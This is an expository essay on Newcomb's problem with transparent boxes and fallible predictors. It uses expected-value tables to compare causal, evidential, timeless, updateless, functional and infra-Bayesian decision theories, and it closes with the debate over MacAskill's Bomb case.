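# Newcomb's Problem with Visible Boxes and an Imperfect Predictor

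## Newcomb's problem with visible boxes, and the theories it tests

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given what one wants and believes. An agent faces two boxes. The small one is transparent and holds $1,000. The large one is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a good record forecast the choice and put the million in the large box only if it expected the agent to one-box. Nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes hold. In a later variant, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. Some decision theories that agree about the original problem disagree about this variant, though many philosophers consider it easier.

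The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick presented it as a case in which two standard principles of choice conflict. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would just take the large box. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, still found no consensus after fifty-seven years. The predictor is usually called Omega. In the online essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right on all hundred observed occasions. Discussions of the problem assume that Omega is honest about the rule it follows.

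### The opaque box

The agent's winnings depend on the choice and on what Omega has already done.

| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let r be Omega's accuracy, the probability that its forecast matches what the agent does. Like Neal, suppose that r is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Someone who learns that an agent has one-boxed should then expect the agent to have won

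r × $1,000,000,

and someone who learns that an agent has two-boxed should expect

(1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000.

The first sum is larger when r × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, which means r is above 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, the two sums are $990,000 and $11,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) compares these sums, so it recommends one-boxing even if Omega predicts only slightly better than a coin flip.

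Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. He averaged Omega's accuracy on one-boxers and on two-boxers, so the two rates need not be equal. He argued that even a quite poor predictor is enough to set the two principles of choice against each other.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the opposite, two-boxing. Let p be the probability that the million is in the box. Omega has already made its prediction, so the agent's choice doesn't change p. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so Omega's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument because two-boxing does better whether or not the million is in the box.

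One-boxers often taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so clever. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there to take when they chose. Omega had reserved it for people who choose irrationally by two-boxers' standards.

### Making the large box visible

Allan Gibbard and William Harper raised the variant in 1978, in an early statement of causal decision theory. In the version that Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes from them, the subject first takes whatever is in the opaque box and learns what it is, and only then decides whether to take the thousand as well. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, presented the version with two transparent boxes, and most later work follows him. (Some older writers, among them David Gauthier and Derek Parfit, use "transparent"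 of a person whose choices others can foresee. That is a different idea, though it turns up in the same debates.)

Making the boxes visible creates a difficulty that the opaque problem does not have. The natural rule for Omega would be to fill the large box if and only if the agent will one-box, but an agent who can see the box may let the choice depend on its contents, and so on what Omega does. Describing such an agent requires a policy, which specifies what the agent will do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. The essay *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* names the four possible policies. One agent always takes one box, and another always takes both. The conformist one-boxes on seeing a full box and two-boxes on seeing an empty one. The contrarian, whom the essay calls the rebel, does the reverse.

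The natural rule cannot be satisfied with the contrarian. If Omega fills the large box, the contrarian takes both boxes, in which case the rule required the large box to be empty. If Omega leaves it empty, the contrarian takes only the large box, in which case the rule required it to be full. Better forecasting would not help, because no forecast would be correct. The conformist causes a milder problem. Both set-ups satisfy the rule, since the conformist one-boxes when the large box is full and two-boxes when it is empty. Omega would be right either way, and the rule does not determine which set-up to choose.

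Drescher repaired this by having Omega simulate the agent on the presumption that the million is in the box. If the simulated agent one-boxes, Omega puts a million in the real box, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state the same condition without mentioning a simulation: the million is there if and only if Omega predicted that the agent would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. What the agent would do on seeing an empty box doesn't affect whether Omega fills it. Every policy now has a definite result, given here for an Omega that makes no mistakes.

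| Policy | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | What Omega does | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | one box | one box | fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | one box | both | fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Always both | both | both | leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | both | one box | leaves it empty | $0 |

In the contrarian's row, the agent faces an empty box, takes only that box, and gets nothing. Omega has predicted correctly here, though the outcome may look like an error. Under Drescher's fill rule, the box is empty because Omega predicted that the agent would take both boxes if the million were there. The rule does not depend on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box.

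### What each theory recommends in front of a full box

Suppose now that the agent looks and the million is there. The choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, with nothing hidden.

An agent who follows CDT ranks acts by their expected effects, tracing what each act would cause and holding everything else fixed. Taking the second box does not make the million vanish, so CDT again recommends taking both. If Omega predicts this, it leaves the box empty, so followers of CDT know that they will rarely see the full box that the question supposes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent who heard about the game in advance would gladly bind itself to one-boxing before Omega made its prediction, because the binding would then help cause the million to be there. Without that commitment, the same agent takes both boxes.

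EDT ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them, given everything one already knows. In the opaque problem, it recommends one-boxing, because learning that one had one-boxed would make the million likely. When the box is visible, the agent already knows whether it contains the million, and the act settles only whether the agent also gets the extra thousand, so EDT recommends two-boxing. (The agent must give both acts some probability beforehand, because expected value can't be calculated conditional on an event of probability zero.) This is awkward for the theory, because an EDT agent on its way to the boxes would pay for a blindfold, expecting to end up worse off if it saw them.

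The three remaining theories all recommend leaving the thousand. Two of them rely on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a mathematical fact that one has not computed. For example, about one in seven odd numbers near 1,000,003 is prime, so a person who has not tested that number might reasonably bet at about those odds that it is prime. No chance is involved, as there would be with a coin, because the number is prime and the opposite answer is a contradiction. The person could resolve the uncertainty by calculation, without observing anything more about the world. An agent can be uncertain about its own decision in the same way. If it decides by a definite procedure, the output of that procedure on a given input is a mathematical fact, which the agent does not know until it finishes deliberating but which Omega may already have computed.

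Timeless decision theory (TDT) builds on this. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) extends the diagrams that causal theorists use to represent what influences what. It adds nodes that stand for the results of computations, and represents the agent as one of these computations. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and Omega's forecast both depend on the same node, the output of the agent's decision procedure. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting that output, along with everything that depends on it. When the agent sees a full box, it believes the million is there. But it also concludes that if its procedure had returned "take both", Omega would have foreseen this and left the box empty. A million is better than that outcome, so the agent one-boxes.

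Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches the same act by a shorter argument. A UDT agent identifies the policy that looked best before it had seen anything, then does what that policy prescribes for what it now sees. The calculation needs only the table of policies above, in which the two policies that one-box on a full box win $1,000,000 and the other two win $1,000 and nothing. If Omega is reliable, the conformist and the unconditional one-boxer do equally well, but even a small chance that Omega wrongly leaves the box empty favors the conformist, who still collects $1,000 in that case. Seeing the full box determines which part of the policy the agent follows, but does not change how it values the policies. TDT and UDT agree in this simple case, but they can recommend different acts when the fill rule also involves a fact the agent does not know, such as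 a far digit of pi.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It relies on what they call subjunctive dependence, which holds between two physical systems when they compute the same function. For example, two working calculators both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, even though neither influences the other. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would not change the other's color. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best result. When it compares outputs, it lets everything that depends on that function vary with the output and holds coincidences fixed.

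FDT also differs from CDT in how it uses what the agent sees. A CDT agent that sees a full box rules out an empty one and then compares acts. An FDT agent treats "my output on seeing a full box" and "my output on seeing an empty box" as two separate quantities, and it learns from what it sees which one it is now deciding. If its output for a full box is "one box", Omega fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. If that output is "both", Omega leaves the box empty, so the agent acts on its output for an empty box and gets $1,000 at most. The FDT agent that sees a full box therefore leaves the thousand, even though it is quite sure the million is there. In the version of FDT that its inventors prefer, the agent chooses among whole policies, which makes the theory very close to UDT.

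To compare its options, an FDT agent has to imagine its decision function returning different outputs for the same input, and work out what else would be different. All but one of these cases are mathematically impossible, because a function can return only one output for a given input, just as a sum has only one answer. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about such impossibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, and in their worked cases they assume that the agent already has a correct diagram of what depends on its decision function.

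### The case for taking the thousand

Most defenders of CDT and most defenders of EDT hold that two-boxing is right when the box is visibly full. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject that view, describe it as the most common one. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius called people who would one-box here "insane". In the opaque problem, a one-boxer can say that leaving the $1,000 goes with a better chance of getting the million. When the box is visibly full, the agent already knows the million is there and gains nothing by leaving the $1,000.

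Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, shows how an evidential theorist can say this and still tease the causal theorist for winning less money. In his dialogue, a one-boxer, Erica, remembers an earlier round of a game show played with transparent cups. Another contestant, Fred, saw $100 in one cup and $10 in the other, and took only the $100. Erica, whose own first cup was empty, agrees that Fred should have taken the $10 too. Fred ended up richer than she did, but she denies that this counts against her, because they faced different choices. Fred knew he had $100 in front of him, and she knew she did not. When the boxes are opaque, she thinks it is fair to compare winnings, because all the contestants have the same evidence.

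I find no flaw in the distinction as such, but it does give up ground.

Lewis conceded in 1981 that the argument over which theory makes its followers richer ends in a standoff. His reason was that an evidential theorist can never expect Omega to reward a choice that EDT forbids, because a convincing announcement of the reward would make EDT recommend that choice. His proof concerns an agent who does not yet know whether the million is there. Once the agent can see inside the box, the announcement no longer changes what EDT recommends, and followers of EDT end up as poor as followers of CDT. Their only remaining reply is the one Lewis gave for two-boxers, that the riches were never theirs to choose.

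Yudkowsky and Soares support the point with a story from Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take the agent to the city only if she predicts that the agent, once safe, will pay her $1,000. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The story has the same structure as the visible-box problem, with reaching the city corresponding to finding the box full, and paying the driver corresponding to leaving the $1,000 behind. Many people feel that the rescued agent should pay, yet would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vividness of the desert, or a feeling of owing something to a rescuer, may explain the difference, and they conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how a problem is described deserve little trust. A defender of two-boxing can accept the parallel but reply that the duty to pay is ethical, and that an agent who cared only about money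 would keep the $1,000.

Greene traces the disagreement to what each side measures. If the contents of the boxes are fixed and only the act varies, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more, whether or not the agent can see inside. If instead the agent's decision theory varies and an accurate predictor responds to it, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to leave with $1,000,000, while the others tend to leave with $1,000.

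## A visible box filled by a predictor that sometimes errs

If Omega never errs, each of the four policies has one certain payoff. If Omega can err, every policy sometimes leads to a full box and sometimes to an empty one, so the agent has to compare average payoffs. Under Drescher's fill rule, Omega still forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box and adds the million only if the forecast is "one box". Let r be the probability that this forecast is right, whatever the agent's policy. An agent that would one-box on seeing a full box then finds the box full with probability r, while an agent that would take both finds it full with probability 1 − r, because Omega has to err for that to happen.

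| Policy | Expected winnings | At r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | r × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Conformist (one box if full, both if empty) | r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always both | (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Contrarian (both if full, one box if empty) | (1 − r) × $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The conformist expects $10 more than the unconditional one-boxer because it collects the thousand when Omega wrongly leaves the box empty. Nobody disputes taking both boxes in that case, but the conformist and the agent that always takes both disagree about what to do when the box is full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use the same figures to show how much followers of CDT and EDT miss out on. Such agents expect $11,000, but would expect $990,010 if they bound themselves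 beforehand to one-box when they see a full box.

Omega needs very little skill for the conformist to come out ahead. The conformist's chance of the million is r instead of 1 − r, an advantage worth (2r − 1) × $1,000,000. Against that, the agent that always takes both gets the thousand every time, while the conformist gives it up whenever the box is full, at an average cost of r × $1,000. The conformist therefore does better when

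(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 > r × $1,000,

which means r above 1,000/1,999, or about 0.50025.

With an opaque box the threshold was 0.5005, because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 every time. When the box is visible, the conformist gives it up only when the box is full, which near the threshold is about half the time. The average cost is therefore about $500, and the predictor's accuracy needs to exceed 0.5 by only about half as much. Always taking one box still gives up the $1,000 every time, so that policy still needs 0.5005. The gap between the conformist's threshold and the opaque-box threshold widens as the prizes get closer together. With prizes of $10 and $1, the threshold is 0.55 for an opaque box and 10/19, or about 0.526, for a conformist with a visible one.

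Omega's two possible errors need not be equally common. Let a be the chance of a full box for an agent that would leave the thousand there, and b the chance for an agent that would take both. The same comparison then comes down to

b < 0.999 × a.

Leaving the thousand earns more on average than taking both boxes if being willing to take both would lower the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points.

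### Forecasting the choice at an empty box

Suppose instead that Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing that the large box is empty. Omega puts the million in the box if it predicts that the agent would still take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The accuracy r now refers to this prediction.

| Policy | Expected winnings | At r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | r × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
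| Conformist | (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + r × $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Always both | (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Contrarian | r × $1,001,000 | $990,990 |

The contrarian, whose policy was the worst under Drescher's rule, now has the best one. It takes both boxes when the visible box is full. When that box is empty, it takes only the empty box, leaving the $1,000 behind and getting nothing. Omega fills the box only for agents it expects to make this seemingly perverse choice, and at 99% accuracy the agent has to make it one time in a hundred. The contrarian does better than the agent that always takes both boxes once accuracy exceeds 1,001/2,001, which also rounds to 0.50025. The reason is similar to the earlier one, since the contrarian gives up the $1,000 only when the box is empty, which again happens about half the time near the threshold.

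The theories still disagree, but now about the empty box rather than the full one. When the box is full, all of them, including UDT and FDT, recommend taking both boxes, because Omega's forecast was not about what the agent does on seeing a full box. When the box is empty, CDT and EDT recommend taking the thousand, and UDT and FDT recommend leaving it. Someone who learned from Drescher's version to one-box when the million is visible would lose money by doing so here.

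So saying that Omega is 99% accurate does not determine what to do unless we also know what it forecasts. The statement may not even describe a possible situation. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, some authors stipulate only that Omega forecasts the agent's actual choice and is nearly always right, although the contrarian makes every such forecast wrong. They report that the philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the problem by forbidding agents to have such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule, which specifies what it would do for each thing it might see, and never on the choice itself. A forecast of what the agent would do on seeing one particular thing is a special case. In a diagram of influences, a forecast of the actual choice would need an arrow from the choice to the forecast and, because the agent sees the result,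 another arrow back. Using the decision rule avoids this loop because the rule comes before both the forecast and the choice.

### What the agent learns from a full box

Under Drescher's rule, a small chance of error also allows EDT to recommend an action. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, has pointed out that EDT can't recommend one if Omega is perfect. To evaluate taking both boxes, EDT needs the agent's expected winnings given that the box is full and the agent takes both. If Omega never errs, that combination has probability zero, and the calculation divides by zero. The online essay *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* likewise calls EDT ill-posed wherever it must condition on an event with probability zero.

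An imperfect Omega can fill the box for an agent who then takes both, so EDT can evaluate that act. Suppose that before looking, the agent gives probability q to one-boxing if the box is full, and that Omega predicts correctly with probability r. The chance that the box is full and the agent takes both is then (1 − q) × (1 − r), which is above zero as long as neither q nor r equals 1. Given a full box, taking both wins $1,001,000 and one-boxing wins $1,000,000. EDT therefore agrees with CDT, and disagrees with FDT, in recommending both boxes, provided the agent gives each act some probability beforehand. This holds whether Omega errs once in a hundred forecasts or once in a billion.

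A full box is also evidence about the agent. By Bayes' rule, an agent that sees one should raise its probability of being a one-boxer from q to

qr / (qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)).

At r = 0.99, seeing the million raises an agent's probability that it will leave the thousand from 50% to 99%, or from 10% to about 92%. An undecided agent who sees the million therefore has strong evidence that it will leave the thousand, but this evidence gives it no reason to do so. If it then takes both boxes, it should conclude that Omega predicted wrongly.

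An agent that already knows its own policy learns from the full box whether Omega predicted correctly, but nothing about itself. The prediction was right if the policy is to one-box and wrong if it is to take both boxes.

For the opaque problem, Neal requires that nothing the participant knows should change the probability of a correct prediction, given either act. Living in Paris, having a headache or having hated a course in decision theory must make no difference. Knowing what is in the large box would violate this requirement. Once the participant has seen that the box is full, the probability that Omega was right is 1 given one-boxing and 0 given two-boxing, however good Omega's record is.

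### Branches that a perfect predictor rules out

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice, partly to handle problems with predictors, and it can assign a value to branches that a perfect predictor makes impossible. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over what might happen, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single distribution. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

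In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained how this applies to Omega. The agent does not try to model how Omega makes its forecasts, and allows that Omega might forecast anything. But it assigns infinite utility to any course of events in which its own act proves a forecast false. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so an agent that plans for the worst case acts as if Omega will be right. The agent never receives the reward if Omega is perfect, because the forecast is never false. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, an early statement of the theory, calls the reward Nirvana. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems*, from the later series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, replaces it with a contradiction. If the act and the forecast conflict, events stop, and that branch adds nothing to the agent's expected loss.

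This leads the agent to one-box when the box is opaque. It also works for visible boxes if Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. If the agent would leave the $1,000 there, its choice would prove Omega wrong whenever Omega had predicted otherwise and left the box empty. So even in the worst case the box is full, and the agent takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000.

The method fails under Drescher's rule. The conformist would one-box if it saw a full box, but in the worst case Omega wrongly predicts that it would take both and leaves the box empty. The conformist then never sees a full box, so it can't show that the prediction was false. It collects $1,000, the same as an agent that always takes both boxes, so the theory ranks the two policies as equal, even though a perfect Omega would give the conformist $1,000,000.

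Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, it requires that the agent's results not depend on what it would do in situations that have probability zero. The conformist and the agent that always takes both boxes differ only at a full box, which the second agent never sees if Omega is perfect, yet their winnings differ by $999,000. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* generalizes the contrast between the two fill rules. The method works when an agent must make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as the contrarian does at the empty box, but not when the agent must make a good situation worse to make it possible.

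Noise restores pseudocausality, but the benefit appears only with repetition. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* gives Omega a small chance ε of filling the box for an agent that would take both. Let ε be 1%. In a single round the two policies still tie. If Omega wrongly treats the conformist as an agent that would take both, the conformist finds an empty box 99% of the time and gets $1,000. The other 1% of the time it finds a full box and one-boxes, which produces a contradiction and counts as no loss. The agent that always takes both also gets $1,000 in 99% of cases. In the rest it gets $1,001,000, which is the best possible result and so also counts as no loss.

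Over many rounds, a single contradiction cancels the whole sequence. The probability that Omega could keep misjudging the conformist without a contradiction is only about 37% over 100 rounds and below 1 in 20,000 over 1,000 rounds, so persistent misjudgment stops being the worst case. The conformist's guaranteed average approaches $1,000,000 a round, while the agent that always takes both boxes stays at $11,000. Noise therefore gives a long-lived infra-Bayesian agent a reason to leave the thousand, whereas it gives EDT a defined answer, which is to take both. The tie remains in the visible-box problem as philosophers usually pose it, with only one round.

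Kosoy also suggested adding noise to the agent, so that it occasionally does the opposite of what it intends. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that an agent facing an empty box would still never expose a wrong forecast. Kosoy replied that in the agent's model, Omega forecasts the intended act, a coin may then reverse that act, and the box's contents depend on the result, so full boxes still occur. Kosoy called this a little hacky, and left open whether pseudocausality is a fair limit on which problems a decision theory has to solve.

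### Where the errors come from

Omega can be 99% accurate for several reasons, and the four-policy tables fit some better than others. They fit best when the error is a slip unrelated to who the agent is or how it reasons, because r is then the same for everyone. For example, Omega might forecast every agent correctly, but the machine that loads the box does the wrong thing one time in a hundred. The noise in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* is a slip in one direction only, with a = 1 and b = ε. By the inequality above, leaving the thousand then earns more on average whenever ε is below 0.999, which is also the essay's upper limit on ε.

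A similar assumption appears in work by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who programmed an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on the opaque problem. Their predictor reads the probability p with which the agent one-boxes and, at accuracy α, forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

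This amounts to reading the agent correctly with probability 2α − 1 and tossing a coin otherwise. With prizes of 10 and 1, the agent switched to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55, the same threshold as for an opaque box. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment checks the calculation more than it tests learning.

Omega may instead err because its model of the agent leaves something out. Errors of this kind cluster. An agent whose reasoning the model captures may face an Omega that is almost never wrong, while an agent that reasons in some unusual way may get a forecast unconnected with its policy. For the second agent a equals b, and leaving the thousand is a plain loss. What matters to an agent is how a and b compare for agents that reason as it does, and Omega's overall score may be a poor guide to that. (If a mathematical fact unknown to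 the agent also helps decide the contents, Omega's apparent errors have yet another source, and the agent might be able to calculate it.)

The overall score can also be misleading in a simpler way. Neal distinguishes Omega's accuracy as measured by an outside observer from the probability that a participant should assign in their own case, and he requires the two to match. He also rejects the philosopher Isaac Levi's looser reading, on which a predictor is accurate if it is right about most people. If 99 people in 100 would take both boxes, an Omega that predicts "both" for everybody is right 99% of the time. It also never fills a box, so nobody gains by taking only one. Neal's definition excludes this Omega by requiring the same accuracy for people who take one box and for people who take two.

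When the boxes are visible, even an honest record of Omega's predictions is hard to interpret. Under Drescher's rule, as Filan noted on AXRP, when Omega predicts that someone would take both boxes and leaves one empty, nobody finds out what that person would have done if it had been full. Observers can check only the people who saw the million. Suppose 99% of those people left the thousand. Omega has shown great skill if only half of the whole population were disposed to leave it, but if 99% were, filling the boxes at random would have produced about the same result.

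### The thousand dollars in view

Suppose the predictor's record is good and the agent has no reason to think itself an exception. The agent looks in the box and sees the million. The case for taking both boxes is that the agent can see $1,001,000 and can have all of it by taking both.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends two-boxing, found when teaching Newcomb's problem that few of the one-boxers in his class were following EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that Omega will supply the million. Schwarz grants that anyone who can commit before the forecast should do so. But this kind of commitment, which he calls binding, turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. An unbound agent that is still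 deliberating in front of a full box can no longer influence the forecast, and the commitment it would have liked to make is not among its options.

An Omega that errs somewhat strengthens the case for taking both boxes. If Omega is perfect, a one-boxer can dismiss $1,001,000 as a payoff nobody ever gets. At 99% accuracy, some people do get it. Among 10,000 conformists, about 9,900 find a full box and leave with $1,000,000, and the other 100 leave with $1,000. Among 10,000 people who always take both, about 100 leave with $1,001,000 and 9,900 with $1,000. Of the people who see a full box, those who take both get $1,000 more than those who don't, and everyone who sees an empty box gets $1,000. The conformists are richer as a group only because more of them find a full box.

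Defenders of the policy view accept every number in that comparison but object to grouping people by what they saw, because how often an agent finds a full box depends on how it makes decisions. MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent doesn't need an earlier opportunity to commit. Even after seeing the million, it can recognize that it would have wanted to commit, and then act as if it had. Omega will have foreseen this with 99% probability.

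They also identify what a decision theory must change to give this advice. It has to evaluate policies instead of single acts, and it has to stop conditioning on what the agent has seen. The first change achieves nothing without the second, because given that the box is full, the best policy is still one that takes both. With both changes, even a causal theory leaves the thousand, since the agent's policy influences Omega's forecast in the ordinary physical way. FDT's special notion of dependence is not needed here. (They classify a version of FDT that does condition on the full box as taking both. TDT escapes that result by letting the contents vary with its imagined output even after it has seen them.)

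The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent that sees a full box should still give weight to the occasions on which it would have found an empty one. Ignoring those occasions lowers its expected winnings, as calculated before the visit, by $979,010, but giving them weight means acting partly for the sake of situations the agent knows it is not in. The cost of doing so is easiest to see under the other fill rule, where on one visit in a hundred the agent leaves $1,000 behind beside an empty box, knowing that this is the exceptional visit. The policy reply becomes harder to accept when following the policy costs far more than $1,000.

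## Bomb: a visible danger left by an almost perfect predictor

In the visible-box problem, an agent that keeps to its policy on an unlucky visit gives up $1,000. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent that keeps to its policy on an unlucky visit dies. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free, but Omega, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent and put a live bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent finds a bomb in Left and a note in which Omega explains that it predicted Right. Taking Left means burning slowly to death. The agent is also the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

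MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw, and some of the verdicts depend on this. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) restates the case so that Omega forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and the error rate applies to that forecast. The calculations below use this version until the discussion of errors.

### The advance calculation

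Everyone takes Left when it is empty, so sensible policies differ only in which box the agent takes when Left contains a bomb. Let V be the sum of money whose loss the agent considers as bad as burning to death.

| On seeing a bomb | If Omega forecasts correctly | If Omega errs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, no loss | bomb, death | 10⁻²⁴ × V |
| Take Right | bomb, pay $100 | Left is empty, no loss | just under $100 |

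The two losses balance when V is about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of only $10⁻¹⁷. An agent using UDT picks the policy with the smaller expected loss and follows it whether or not it sees a bomb. At the same $10 million valuation, taking Left would remain the better policy with a much less accurate predictor, as long as Omega erred less than about once in 100,000 forecasts.

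An FDT agent chooses Left by considering what would follow from each output its decision function could give when it sees a bomb. If the output were "Right", the simulation would also have returned "Right", Omega would have planted the bomb, and the agent would pay $100. If the output were "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left", and the box would almost certainly be empty and free to take. As with a full box, seeing the bomb determines only which output the agent is choosing.

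CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right, for the same reasons that they recommend taking both boxes when the million is visible. An agent who sees the bomb is choosing between death and losing $100, so Omega's accuracy doesn't affect either theory's recommendation.

Taking Left unless it holds a bomb is the policy in the second row. Omega predicts that an agent with this policy would take Right on seeing a bomb, so it puts a bomb in Left, and the agent pays $100 almost every time.

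### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that knows the state of the world and what each option would give it should take the option that gives it the most. Expected utility is a method for handling uncertainty, and such an agent has none, so he thinks every acceptable theory should obey the principle. FDT violates it. He anticipates the objection that a good reasoner is never wholly certain about a matter of fact. He answers that an agent may be certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that a similar principle could be framed for near-certainty.

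Several readers replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver after a rescue from the desert, and leaving $1,000 behind when the million is visible. Anyone who accepts FDT's advice in those cases has therefore already rejected the principle. It isn't a neutral way to settle the dispute, though Bomb does show how much an agent may lose by rejecting it.

Vaniver, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, gave a milder counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. A predictor bets $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin. Either side can refuse to pay after losing, but the predictor pays only agents it expects would pay if they lost. An agent that pays when it loses gains 50 cents per bet on average. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay whenever it loses, so it never collects when it wins.

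MacAskill thinks such cases are appealing because Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure would be best to have, whereas CDT and EDT are theories of which act is right. A causal theorist can say that it is better to be the sort of person who would take Left, but that Right is still the better act. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on the essay, accepts the distinction but thinks it is awkward for CDT and EDT, because agents who follow either theory would often choose FDT if they could pick a procedure for later problems, while agents who follow FDT would keep it.

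### "It almost never happens"

Most defences of Left begin by noting that an agent who would take it almost never finds a bomb there. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) argues that such an agent keeps its $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. It quotes Vaniver, who compared MacAskill's objection to calling the victims of a plane crash morons for having boarded. Demski compares it to the complaint of a gambler who takes a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds, loses, and calls the bet irrational.

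The obvious reply is that the rare case has happened to this agent. The agent in Bomb is more like someone who learns at the gate that this flight will crash and boards anyway, because flights are generally safe, than like a passenger who boards unaware. The agent can also still escape by paying $100, whereas the gambler has nothing left to decide.

These corrections are fair, but the comparison with flying also omits the feature the defence depends on, which is that an agent's willingness to take Left despite a visible bomb keeps the predictor from putting bombs there. Willingness to board a doomed plane doesn't make planes safer. Vaniver's coin bet is the better parallel because its agent could also escape the loss, and being the kind of agent that would escape is what ruins the bet.

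Demski also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a procedure that puts agents into the situation, and should judge a theory by how its followers fare under that procedure. In Bomb, Omega's error rate supplies the procedure. If the problem specified only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, with no predictor, FDT would recommend Right, as other theories do. The disagreement matches a distinction in game theory between requiring a plan to be best from the start of a game and requiring it to be best from every later point too, including points that the plan makes unlikely. Demski thinks the first requirement is the one that matters, while MacAskill's principle amounts to insisting on the second, which gives Right.

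A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* goes further and denies that the described situation should be assumed real. A policy prescribes acts even for observations that never occur, and a predictor can examine those prescriptions, so asking what an agent would do beside a bomb does not establish that any agent is beside one. On this reading, the two sides are answering different questions, which explains some of the misunderstanding between them. But it does not help an agent who is actually facing the bomb. MacAskill stipulated that the improbable event occurred, and a theory meant to guide agents should cover that case.

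In another defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real chooser or Omega's simulation, so it never takes Left knowing for certain that it will burn. If it is the simulation, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real box. A reader replied with a case in which Omega only studies the agent's brain and simulates nobody. FDT seems to recommend Left there for the same reasons, but the agent has no grounds to suspect that it is a simulation. The simulation argument therefore cannot be the whole case for Left.

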